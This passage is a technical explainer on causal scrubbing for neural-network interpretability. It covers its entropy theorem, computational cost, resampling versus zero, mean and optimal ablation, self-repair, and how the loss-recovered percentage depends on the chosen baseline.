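According to Lemma 1, the inputs to each node of the interpretation have the same joint distribution in scrubbed runs as in ordinary runs on the dataset. In the toy case, the inputs to D′ are the values of A′ and B′. If both are true on 40% of the dataset, both will be true in 40% of scrubbed runs. Scrubbing also preserves any correlation between A′ and B′.

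The proof depends on a simple fact about drawing twice. Take a dataset of ten inputs, with A′ true on six of them and false on four. The program has a reference that is equally likely to be any of the ten, and it replaces the reference with a random input from the same group. The chance of ending up with a particular input from the group of six is

$$\frac{6}{10} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{10},$$

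and for an input from the group of four it is $\frac{4}{10} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{10}$. The replacement has the same distribution as the reference. Since the first reference comes straight from the dataset, the same holds for every later one, however far back the program goes. Each node of the interpretation therefore receives the values it would have on a typical input.

Many distributions over lists of inputs satisfy Lemma 1, including that of an ordinary run, which uses the same input for every path. **Theorem 2** states that causal scrubbing produces the distribution with the greatest entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a random quantity is. For a quantity with probabilities $p_i$, it is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. The scrubbed inputs are thus as random as they can be while still giving each node of the interpretation its usual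 combinations of values, and they keep only the correlations that the hypothesis requires.

The proof works back from the output, one node at a time. Let $w$ be the inputs to a node of the interpretation, $o$ its output, and $r$ the values on the other branches at that stage. Because $w$ determines $o$,

$$H(w, r) = H(o, r) + H(w \mid o) - \mathrm{MI}(w; r \mid o),$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\mathrm{MI}(w; r \mid o)$ is the information that $w$ and $r$ share once $o$ is known. The previous stage of the proof has already shown that $H(o, r)$ is as large as possible, and Lemma 1 fixes $H(w \mid o)$. The last term cannot be negative, so the total is greatest when that term is zero. Causal scrubbing achieves this because it chooses $w$ afresh among all the possibilities that give the same $o$, without regard to the other branches. With a finite number of possible inputs, only one distribution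 reaches the maximum.

The same argument gives a formula for the amount of randomness in a scrubbed run. The entropy of the scrubbed inputs equals the entropy of the interpretation's output plus the sum, over all nodes, of the entropy of each node's inputs minus the entropy of its output. The tester can therefore randomise exactly as much information as the nodes discard. Suppose an input consists of three random bits, and the interpretation has two nodes that each read the first bit and pass it to the output node. An ordinary run contains 3 bits of randomness, because both paths have the same input. A scrubbed run contains 5, because the two inputs share their first bit but have independent second and third bits. If each node instead passed on all three bits, it would discard nothing, the two inputs would always be identical, and the run would test nothing. The budget suggested as a guard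 against lookup tables would limit this loss of randomness.

These results explain why causal scrubbing is a demanding test, but they apply to the values in the interpretation, not to the network's activations. Node D still receives activations from A, B and C that may never occur together on a real input. If the loss rises, the hypothesis may have left out a relationship between those activations that the network depends on.

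### The cost of following every path

The program visits a node once for every path that leads from it to the output through important nodes, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. Residual streams make this growth fast, because information can pass through each layer or go around it. If a hypothesis about GPT-2 small treated each of its 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers as one important node, with all the connections between them, there would be $2^{24}$ paths, or almost 17 million.

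*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC, calls causal scrubbing impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses, because each path requires part of a forward pass (a run of the network from input to output). ACDC avoids most of this computation by considering only hypotheses about which paths matter, not what information they carry. In a reply under the main post, Redwood Research confirmed that the amount of computation is exponential in the worst case and mentioned several efforts to fix this.

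Many hypotheses take much less computation to test than this. Whenever the program reaches an unimportant node, it needs only an ordinary run on one random input, so the amount of computation depends less on the size of the network's graph than on the number of important paths. The most detailed hypothesis about the parenthesis checker, for example, has many branches but needs only 51 inputs. A tester could also reduce the computation for a large hypothesis by swapping activations on a random selection of branches, though this would make the test less strict.

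### Inputs without a match

Step 4 needs inputs that agree with the reference, and the dataset may not contain any other than the reference itself. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis that depends on a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 of a text and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. A large collection of web pages probably contains only one such text. The program would then keep drawing the reference and replace the activation with an identical one. The loss would not change, so the test would not detect a false claim about that node.

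A low scrubbed loss is therefore better evidence when each reference has many possible replacements. A researcher can check this before running the test by counting how many items in the dataset share each value of each interpretation node. If there are too few, the researcher can generate matching inputs instead of searching the dataset for them. This is easy for strings of parentheses or sentences built from a template, because a program can produce as many as needed, but it is much harder for ordinary text.

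### Continuous features and weighted swaps

The exact-match rule is most restrictive for continuous features. For example, if a node is supposed to represent the proportion of open parentheses in a long string, the tester cannot swap its activations between strings with proportions of 0.50 and 0.51. Scrubbing only the difference between the actual activation and a predicted one avoids this, but the tester then needs a formula for the prediction.

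The developers of causal scrubbing considered the exact-match rule inconsistent with how they used the results. The rule is as strict as possible about which swaps to allow, yet they accepted hypotheses that preserved performance only approximately. If a small loss of performance is acceptable, a small difference in a feature arguably should be too.

In an experimental, generalised version of the method, the hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap. A researcher could make swaps between similar values likely and swaps between distant values rare. The hypotheses then form a continuous space, so a computer can search it by gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. In the original version, each swap is either permitted or forbidden, so gradient descent has no continuous values to adjust.

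The generalised version had unresolved problems when Redwood Research described it in 2022. One was that the union of two hypotheses could be defined in several ways, none obviously the most principled. Ordinary hypotheses can be combined by permitting a swap only if both permit it, but there is no equally clear rule when one hypothesis gives a swap a probability of 0.2 and the other gives it 0.6. Redwood needed a rule for a proposed check in which an adversary adds details to someone else's hypothesis.

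### Available software

Redwood Research published the posts in December 2022 without code. It later released its software, along with teaching material from REMIX, its in-person interpretability programme. But in a reply, the team advised people who wanted to use causal scrubbing to write their own version, because the software was probably not worth the trouble unless they had another reason to use it.

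The algorithm is short enough for people to implement themselves. One reader wrote a limited version over a weekend and reported that it worked on the single example tried. Another wrote one by hand to check explanations of modular addition. A newer toolkit of interpretability tests also includes a ready-made script, which its documentation page *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* lists next to a script for activation patching. A new user's main task is rewriting the network's graph so that its nodes match the hypothesis, which has to be done for each project.

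## Choosing what replaces an activation

Causal scrubbing replaces an activation with its value on another input. An experimenter can also set a component to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to a constant trained to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. These options test different claims, so the same component can look essential under one and irrelevant under another.

### What each replacement tests

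Let $A(x)$ be a component's activation on input $x$, and let $M_A(x, a)$ be the model's output on $x$ when the experimenter sets that activation to $a$.

| Replacement | Value of $a$ | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The model performs as well with no output from the component |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ over the dataset | The model performs as well when the component gives its average output on every input |
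| Resampling | $A(X')$ for a random input $X'$ | The model performs as well when the component's output is typical but unrelated to the current input |
| Optimal constant | $a^*$ | There is some fixed output with which the model performs nearly as well |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the optimal constant. They define it as

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(x, a), M(x))\big]$$

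and search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Their loss $\mathcal{L}$ compares the ablated model's output with the original model's output, not with the correct answer.

All four replacements remove the component's information about the current input, but they differ in what else they remove. Setting the activation to zero also removes information that is the same on every input. Using the mean keeps that constant part but removes the variation. Resampling keeps the constant part and the usual amount of variation, and breaks only the link to the current input.

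*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives an example of how zeroing and resampling differ. The example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports at each position what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries no useful information except the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Zeroing this connection destroys that information, while resampling preserves it. Whether the connection belongs in the explanation depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the behaviour.

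### The case for resampling

The claim that a node is unimportant concerns only the information it carries, not whether the model would still work without it. Redwood Research chose resampling because it tests this claim, and gave three reasons for distrusting zeros and means as replacements.

Replacing an activation with zero or its mean can give the network a value unlike any it normally produces. If a component's activations form a ring, for example, their mean lies in the empty middle. Training never shaped the network's response to that point, so the ablated model may do better or worse than it should.

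Mean ablation also has an unpredictable effect on the loss. Suppose a model that predicts a number gives larger answers when an irrelevant module is set to its mean. Mean ablation will then raise the loss on data where the model already guesses too high, which makes the module look useful, and lower the loss on data where it guesses too low.

Replacing an activation with zero or its mean also removes variation that the network may depend on. Redwood gives the example of a network with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The network normally computes its answer from M1 and M2. If dropout switches off M2, the network uses M3 instead and does almost as well.

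Suppose M2 outputs +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and later layers use M3 only when M2 outputs 0. The mean of M2 is then 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation both set its output to 0. Later layers use M3, the loss hardly changes, and the claim that M2 is irrelevant seems right. Resampling instead gives M2 the value +1 or −1 from another input, which is wrong half of the time. Later layers use this value as they normally would, and the loss rises.

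Resampling gives the right result here, because the network does use M2 on ordinary inputs and an explanation that omits it is false. Redwood concedes that the example is somewhat unrealistic, but the example also shows how resampling differs from optimal ablation, a later method. The best constant for M2 is 0, so optimal ablation would make M2 look unimportant too. That result would correctly show that the network can do without M2, even though the network uses it on ordinary inputs.

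### The noise that resampling adds

An obvious objection to resampling is that it adds noise, which a constant would not. A simple case shows when this matters. Suppose a network's prediction is $s + n$, where $n$ is one component's output, with mean 0, and $s$ is everything else. Let $e$ be the correct answer minus $s$, which is what the component would ideally supply. The average squared errors are:

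| Run | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Original | $\mathbb{E}[e^2] + \mathbb{E}[n^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[en]$ |
| Mean (here also zero) | $\mathbb{E}[e^2]$ |
| Resampling | $\mathbb{E}[e^2] + \mathbb{E}[n^2]$ |

Resampling raises the loss by $2\,\mathbb{E}[en]$, which is zero exactly when the component's output is uncorrelated with what the rest of the network leaves out. A test for relevant information should behave this way. As with the interference term in the one-neuron example, the noise doesn't raise the loss if the component is irrelevant.

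Mean ablation changes the loss by $2\,\mathbb{E}[en] - \mathbb{E}[n^2]$. If the component is pure noise, this change is negative, so the ablated network has a lower loss than the original. The change can also be zero for an informative component, if its output is in the right direction on average but twice as large as it should be.

The noise matters when the rise in loss is used to measure a component's importance. If the component supplies exactly what is missing, so that $n = e$, the original error is 0. Mean ablation raises it to $\mathbb{E}[n^2]$ and resampling raises it to $2\,\mathbb{E}[n^2]$, so the component appears twice as important under resampling.

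*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an image-recognition network. Resampling a block's output disturbed the network about $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as replacing it with the mean, because two random samples typically differ more from each other than one sample does from the mean. Resampling did significantly more damage than mean replacement in seven of twelve blocks and significantly less in none.

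### False information

Li and Janson argue that an ablation can do harm in two ways. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives contradictory signals. To measure deletion alone, they ask how well the model could do without the component.

No replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower average loss than the optimal constant, $a^*$. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the activation is fixed at $a$. Resampling gives the average of $g$ over many values of $a$, which cannot be lower than the minimum, $g(a^*)$. Any excess over the minimum must come from spoofing, because the constant carries no more information about the input than the random value does.

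Li and Janson measured this excess by ablating each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. For the median component, optimal ablation raised the loss 11.1% as much as zero ablation did, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. They also searched for circuits of 1,000 edges, ablating everything else. The best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss gap 88% smaller than the best one under resampling and 62% smaller than the best one under mean ablation.

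These results are good evidence for using optimal ablation to rank components by how much the model depends on them. They are weaker evidence against using resampling to test whether a node is unimportant. False information can raise the loss only if later parts of the network respond to it, and the hypothesis that the node is irrelevant implies that they do not respond in any way that matters. The choice of loss also accounts for part of the gap. In the simple case above, the loss measured against the model's own predictions is $\mathbb{E}[n^2]$ for the mean and $2\,\mathbb{E}[n^2]$ for resampling, whether or not the component is useful.

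In causal scrubbing, optimal ablation can replace only the unimportant nodes, because it uses a constant, and the replacement for an important node has to preserve the feature that the hypothesis assigns to it. The constants also need retraining whenever the hypothesis changes, because the best value for one component depends on which others are ablated.

### Combinations the model never meets

A resampled activation is realistic on its own, but it may not fit with the activations around it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a network's normal activations have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius $r$. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from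 the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce an activation outside the normal range unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinates, where each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others.

Causal scrubbing creates unusual combinations of activations whenever it draws neighbouring activations from different inputs, so the objection that zeros and means produce unusual activations also applies to resampling. Grant and colleagues divide departures from ordinary activations into harmless ones, which do not affect later layers, and "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways that no ordinary input does. A pernicious departure could make a false hypothesis pass the test or a true one fail.

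Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for pernicious cases in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They intervened on the residual stream and checked whether successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. None did when they replaced the whole stream at one position with its value from another prompt, and at most 0.8% did for any of their standard interventions. They then planted hidden pathways in the models to test the check itself. It caught 80–94% of the cases in which individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. Swapping activations from many inputs at once creates this sort of combination, so the low rates for the standard interventions offer little reassurance about causal scrubbing.

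Changing one component at a time avoids some strange combinations but doesn't show how components interact. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the measured effect of patching one component also includes its interactions with others. These interactions grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations, and are negligible when the model is nearly linear between the two. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compares changes at a single site with joint changes. In 171 of 185 cases, the mean squared difference that a predicted interaction would make was more than ten times larger under joint changes than under single-site changes. Testing whether components work together therefore requires changing several at once and accepting some unusual states.

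### How far circuit scores move

The choice of replacement can change how faithful a published circuit appears. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In the original test, which used means, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Resampling gave systematically lower scores than the mean. Ablating the connections between components instead of whole components gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% at the token positions that the circuit specifies. The scores also depended on how many sentences were used to calculate the mean.

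Another of its tests shows spoofing. The model had to name an athlete's sport from three possible answers. Replacing the whole model's activations with means gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resampling gave 0%, because every replacement came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and so inserted a wrong answer. Causal scrubbing draws from the whole dataset by default, so some of its replacements would have matched the right sport.

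The effect of the replacement also depends on whether the test removes the circuit or keeps it and replaces everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that zeros, means and resampled values agreed to within seven percentage points when the experimenters removed a circuit from a model. When they kept the circuit and replaced everything else, the original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampling. Zeros gave the best score for a reason unrelated to the circuit. Many components outside it make the predicted token less likely, and zeroing them removes that effect.

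In some models, zero and mean ablation have almost the same effects. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two on grammatical tasks. Their effects had a correlation between 0.988 and 0.999 in five model families whose average activations are close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. This difference matters because much of the research on circuits uses GPT-2.

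### Self-repair

The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found are an example of self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by resampling individual attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and resampling it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the remaining 0.3.

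Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, mostly in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that the model sometimes did better after the ablation. Part of it came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream by its length. Ablating a helpful head tends to shorten the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, normalisation amplified the remaining signal 90.66% of the time with resampling, 98.75% with means and 100% with zeros. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

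The rest of self-repair may not be a response to damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge statements true or false. They paired each statement with a version that had the opposite answer, and placed every possible replacement $v$ for a neuron's activation on one scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ is its activation on the opposite statement minus its activation on the current one. The original activation is at $\lambda = 1$, the midpoint at 0 and the activation from the opposite statement at −1.

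Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so that $m = 3$ and $\Delta = -4$. Setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -1.5$, a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement itself produces. Resampling from another true statement with an activation of 4.5 gives $\lambda = 0.75$, which removes little of the signal. The same ablation method therefore changes the signal by different amounts on different inputs.

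Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 downstream directions, and for 68 of them the contribution to the verdict changed roughly linearly with the dose. Most of these directions opposed the neuron's signal even in the intact model, and their opposition weakened as the signal did. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent repair is a weakening of opposition that was already present. They found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in the circuit for indirect object identification. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation on their task, while Rushing and Nanda put its share at around 30% on ordinary text. This disagreement is unresolved because Ahmad and colleagues studied only one kind of judgement at one token.

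Causal scrubbing limits self-repair because it computes unimportant activations in ordinary runs on other inputs. A backup component that the hypothesis omits therefore cannot respond to a swap elsewhere, but important nodes and normalisation steps downstream of the swap can still compensate for it.

### Controls for size and place

Replacing an activation may raise the loss only because that part of the network is fragile. Kousar and Zia tested for this in MambaVision, a family of image-recognition networks that combine attention with another kind of layer. They replaced each block's output with its mean and measured the fall in accuracy on 50,000 images. As a control, they shuffled the components of the change this made and applied the result at the same place, so that it had the same size but no longer matched what the block had computed.

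In the smallest model, replacing a block with its mean lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled control lowered it by almost as much. The 90% interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points. In two attention-only networks, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more than the control, so comparing the two can detect lost content. Part of the contrast arises because ablating a single block in MambaVision does little damage.

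When Kousar and Zia replaced all six attention blocks of the smallest model together, the effect was 6.96 times the sum of the individual effects, compared with 2.52 times for shuffled changes that preserved the alignment between blocks. The blocks therefore jointly carry information that cannot be found by testing them one at a time, which supports making all the swaps in one run.

Comparisons with other components are just as informative. The study of grammatical agreement replaced the 1% of units most involved in each task with a mean value, and performance fell by 7.88% on average. Replacing random units in the same way lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop had little to do with which units the experimenters chose.

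In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) used stricter controls on a word-copying task in GPT-2 small. Huang chose five heads on half of the examples and zeroed them one at a time on the other half. The log-probability of the correct word fell by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. The evidence that these heads matter specifically for copying was weak and became weaker in a larger run.

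Huang had also found existing code that mistakenly zeroed part of an attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together. The resulting effects had almost no correlation with the correct ones ($r = 0.057$), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A resampling test that replaced activations at the same point would also be invalid.

### What to use today

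Resampling from the dataset, with the loss measured against the correct answers, is still the best way to test whether a node is unimportant. It matches the claim in the hypothesis, and it doesn't give an explanation a better score for removing noise that is present in the real network. However, the size of the increase in loss is a poor measure of how much the network depends on the node. Optimal ablation measures this better, if training the constants is practical. Zero ablation is the hardest to justify, except when testing whether a component's constant output matters.

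Running a second type of ablation takes little extra work and is often informative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation for this reason. If resampling raises the loss and mean ablation does not, the network may have a fallback like M3, or the swap may have created a combination of activations that the network cannot handle. Drawing the suspect activations from one shared input helps distinguish these cases because it restores the relationships between them. If the loss stays high, applying a shuffled change of the same size can show whether that part of the network is simply fragile.

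## Scoring the result: loss recovered

A causal scrubbing run produces an average loss, which is hard to judge on its own. Redwood Research therefore converts it into a percentage called loss recovered, on which the original model scores 100% and a deliberately bad baseline scores 0%. The percentage is convenient for comparing hypotheses about one model, but it depends heavily on the baseline.

### The formula

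Let $E_{\text{model}}$ be the original model's average loss, $E_{\text{scrubbed}}$ the scrubbed loss and $E_{\text{baseline}}$ the baseline's loss. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{E_{\text{scrubbed}} - E_{\text{baseline}}}{E_{\text{model}} - E_{\text{baseline}}} \cdot 100\%.$$

Suppose the original loss is 0.2 and the baseline loss is 1.2. A scrubbed loss of 0.5 then scores 70%. The scrubbed loss can fall outside the range between the other two, so the score can be above 100% or below 0%. A scrubbed loss of 0.1 scores 110%, and one of 1.3 scores −10%.

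Scores exceed 100% when the swaps remove something that was hurting the model's performance, such as interference between two features. Scores are negative when the swaps make the model perform worse than the baseline, which can easily happen if the replacements insert wrong answers, as in the test on athletes' sports.

A score of 110% is no better than one of 90%, because both scrubbed losses are equally far from the loss that the hypothesis is supposed to explain. Research on circuits has often blurred this point. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different goals, and gave each goal its own measure. Let $f(k)$ be the score, written as a fraction, of a circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the model's edges. The two measures are

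$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

The first is higher for circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the model. The second penalises departures from the model's performance in either direction. Mueller and colleagues recommend the second for explaining the full algorithm a model uses, which is also the aim of causal scrubbing.

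### Shuffled labels as the baseline

Redwood Research's standard baseline keeps the model's predictions but pairs each one with the correct answer to a randomly chosen input. Causal scrubbing does the same when testing the hypothesis that the model's output is unrelated to its input. Someone with no idea how the model works could always propose that hypothesis, so it is a natural zero point for a method meant to explain why a model makes its predictions.

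The shuffled-label loss is higher than the loss of a sensible guess made without looking at the input. The study of the parenthesis checker shows why. About 26% of its strings are balanced, and the model is almost always right and very confident. After shuffling, a prediction is still right if the two strings are both balanced or both unbalanced, which happens with probability

$$0.26^2 + 0.74^2 \approx 0.61.$$

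The other 39% of predictions are confidently wrong. The shuffled-label loss is 4.30, or about 11 for each wrong prediction. A log loss of 11 means the model gave the truth a probability of roughly one in 60,000.

A guesser who knows only the proportion of balanced strings can avoid these costly mistakes by answering "26% likely to be balanced" every time. The average loss of this constant guess is

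$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.573.$$

### Worse than a rock

The original parenthesis checker has a loss of 0.0003. Under Redwood Research's most detailed hypothesis about it, the scrubbed loss is 1.22, so the score is

$$\frac{1.22 - 4.30}{0.0003 - 4.30} \approx 72\%.$$

The constant guess scores about 87% by the same formula, although it ignores the input. After publication, one author pointed out that the scrubbed model had a worse loss than the constant guess and conceded that the study should have included the comparison.

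The author still considered the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed model makes predictions as extreme as the original's, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. The author expected that rescaling the model's confidence with a simple fit to the data would make it do much better than a constant guess. Tao Lin, who had written the software, replied that there was nothing wrong with evaluating models in ways that make them worse than rocks, but that the authors should not expect anyone else to care about the numbers without very extensive justification.

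The study's accuracy figures support the author's expectation. The scrubbed model classifies 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right for only 74%. If someone kept the scrubbed model's verdicts but gave each one a confidence of 82%, the average loss would be

$$-(0.82 \ln 0.82 + 0.18 \ln 0.18) \approx 0.47,$$

which is lower than the constant guess's 0.573. The scrubbed model therefore retains real information about the strings, and its high loss comes largely from overconfidence. Lin's objection still applies to the published percentage, because a reader who sees "72%" will not suspect that a constant would score higher.

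The same scrubbed model gets very different scores on different scales:

| Scale | Value at 0% | Value at 100% | Scrubbed model | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, with shuffled labels as baseline | 4.30 | 0.0003 | 72% | 87% |
| Loss, with the constant guess as baseline | 0.573 | 0.0003 | −113% | 0% |
| Accuracy, with shuffled labels as baseline | 61% | 100% | 54% | 33% |

Sampling error is small by comparison. The standard error of the scrubbed loss is 0.07, which is less than two percentage points on the published scale. A published score should therefore come with the underlying losses, including the loss of a constant guess.

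### Scores with other baselines

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood Research's study of a two-layer language model, used a different baseline. The aim was to explain only what the induction heads contribute to predicting text, so the researchers set 0% at the model's loss when its two induction heads run on an unrelated text and everything else runs normally. This loss was 0.213 and the original loss was 0.160, so the whole scale spans 0.053.

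One percentage point therefore represents a loss difference of about 0.0005 in the induction study and 0.043 in the parenthesis study, about 80 times as much, so percentages from the two studies cannot be compared. If the induction study had used shuffled labels as its baseline, and these gave a loss of 5, the model with its induction heads scrambled would score about 99% and the first, naive hypothesis only slightly more. The study's narrower baseline makes the difference visible by scoring them 0% and 35%. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* also warns that the percentage is "not actually a fraction", so a score of 35% does not mean that the naive hypothesis explains 35% of the mechanism.

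Circuit researchers often use a formula of the same form, with a fully ablated model at 0%. Mueller and colleagues apply it to the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers instead of the loss. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines 0% as the performance of the model with every node set to its mean. The type of ablation affects these scores by changing both the circuit's performance and the 0% point. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* observes that Wang and colleagues would have had much less confidence in their circuit for indirect object identification, and might have included different edges, if they had seen scores above 100% or below 0%.

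A very bad baseline makes almost any result look good. This problem has come up with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into features and then reconstruct the activations from them. Suppose a language model has a loss of 2, and deleting its residual stream halfway through raises the loss to 13. If the reconstructed activations give a loss of 3, they recover 91% of the loss. But a rise from 2 to 3 is a severe loss of ability, and a much smaller model might do as well. Some critics would therefore prefer to measure how much less compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the reconstruction. This is difficult to estimate, but it would have a clear meaning without an ablated baseline.

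The score is undefined if the model does no better than the baseline. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* includes a model that should report whether two bits differ but always returns the first bit. It is wrong half the time, and so are its shuffled predictions. The formula then divides by zero, and we can compare only the raw losses.

### Average losses or individual outputs

Loss recovered compares two averages, so a scrubbed model can score 100% while giving different outputs from the original on many inputs, as long as its average loss is the same. A stricter test would compare the two models on each input and then average the differences. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at the loss on individual examples for this reason, and mentions that Redwood's researchers had begun to do so. According to a comment there, the choice was controversial even among the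 researchers who developed the method.

The authors' main reason for comparing averages is that a hypothesis should not have to explain noise. A randomly initialised network gives a particular output for every input, and an explanation that matched them all would have to describe the network's random weights in detail, although the network does nothing interesting. Trained networks have noise too. In the example of one neuron that carries two features, scrubbing the interference term $2w_1w_2x_1x_2$ leaves the average loss unchanged but alters the outputs. The mean squared difference between the old and new outputs is

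$$4w_1^2w_2^2 + 4w_1^2w_2^2 = 8w_1^2w_2^2.$$

A test based on the distance between outputs would count this difference against a correct hypothesis. A defender of the average loss gave a practical version of the argument in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. Someone might want to know why a model does well on its validation data so they can judge whether it will do well elsewhere, and understanding random interference would not help with that.

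One reader objected that a hypothesis can recover all of the loss even when the scrubbed network computes a different function. In the reader's example, a large network has learned to output $\sin x$, and the tester measures its squared error on data where the correct answer is always 0. If the scrubbed network outputs $\cos x$, both networks have an average loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ over whole periods, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. The mean squared distance between the two outputs is 1, so comparing them directly would reveal the difference.

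An author replied that the tester in this example had chosen the wrong quantity to explain, and should measure $|\sin x - M(x)|$ to explain why the network matches $\sin x$. A tester who uses squared error against 0 is explaining why the network does as badly as it does, and $\cos x$ does just as badly. The reader answered that the tester of a real network may not know that it computes a sine, and proposed requiring both a similar loss and similar outputs. The reader noted that these two requirements coincide as the original model's loss approaches zero. This is right for squared error, since two models with no error must both give the correct answers. The average loss is therefore most misleading for models that perform poorly, which are also the ones with the most noise.

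The author's second reply was that matching outputs would not solve the whole problem either. Suppose the network has three components and computes

$$f(x) = \sin x + \sin x - \sin x.$$

A hypothesis that includes only one of the positive components gives exactly the right output on every input, but it omits two components that cancel each other, much like the heads that make the correct name less likely in indirect object identification. The author accepted that comparing outputs would reject more false hypotheses, but did not think this justified having to explain noise. The author also suspected that a hypothesis that does well on one measure and badly on all others has been overfitted to that measure.

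Comparing outputs has since become common in circuit research. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, defines faithfulness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities for the next token are from the model's. It also reports the circuit's accuracy, which is useful because the two measures can disagree.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often this happens. They paired circuits of equal size, found by four automated methods on four language-model tasks, and checked which circuit in each pair better reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. For three tasks this meant giving the same answers as the model, and for the fourth, completing the task correctly. With resampled replacements, the worse circuit had the better KL divergence score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on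 the method.

Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a small change in probabilities can alter the top answer while a larger one leaves it unchanged. Many of the errors also make little difference. In a separate test, Geng and colleagues made pairs of circuits by editing known ones, and KL divergence with resampling ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs. In those cases, that circuit was worse by 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points on average, depending on the task. These results show that matching the model's probabilities is an imperfect guide to matching its answers, but they aren't evidence for using the average loss instead, which the experiments did not test.

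Average loss is still a reasonable main score for causal scrubbing when the question is why a model performs well. The distance between the original and scrubbed models' outputs is a useful second measure. If the loss matches but the outputs do not, the tester should find out whether the difference comes from noise or from a mistake in the hypothesis.

### What a percentage means

The authors warned from the start that the percentage is mainly useful for comparing losses. Readers still want to know whether 72% or 86% is a good score. In a comment on Redwood Research's main post a few months later, Buck Shlegeris wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Shlegeris called the earlier belief that "loss explained" had a clear meaning a substantial mistake, and thanked Tao Lin in particular for pressing the point.

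In a comment, Shlegeris gave "numbers like 20% and 50%" as typical scores for the explanations of induction and the parenthesis checker. The scores published in the main post are different, ranging from 35% to 86% in its summary of the induction study and from 72% to 88% in its table for the parenthesis checker. Shlegeris does not explain the difference in the comment, so the published figures are the ones to cite.

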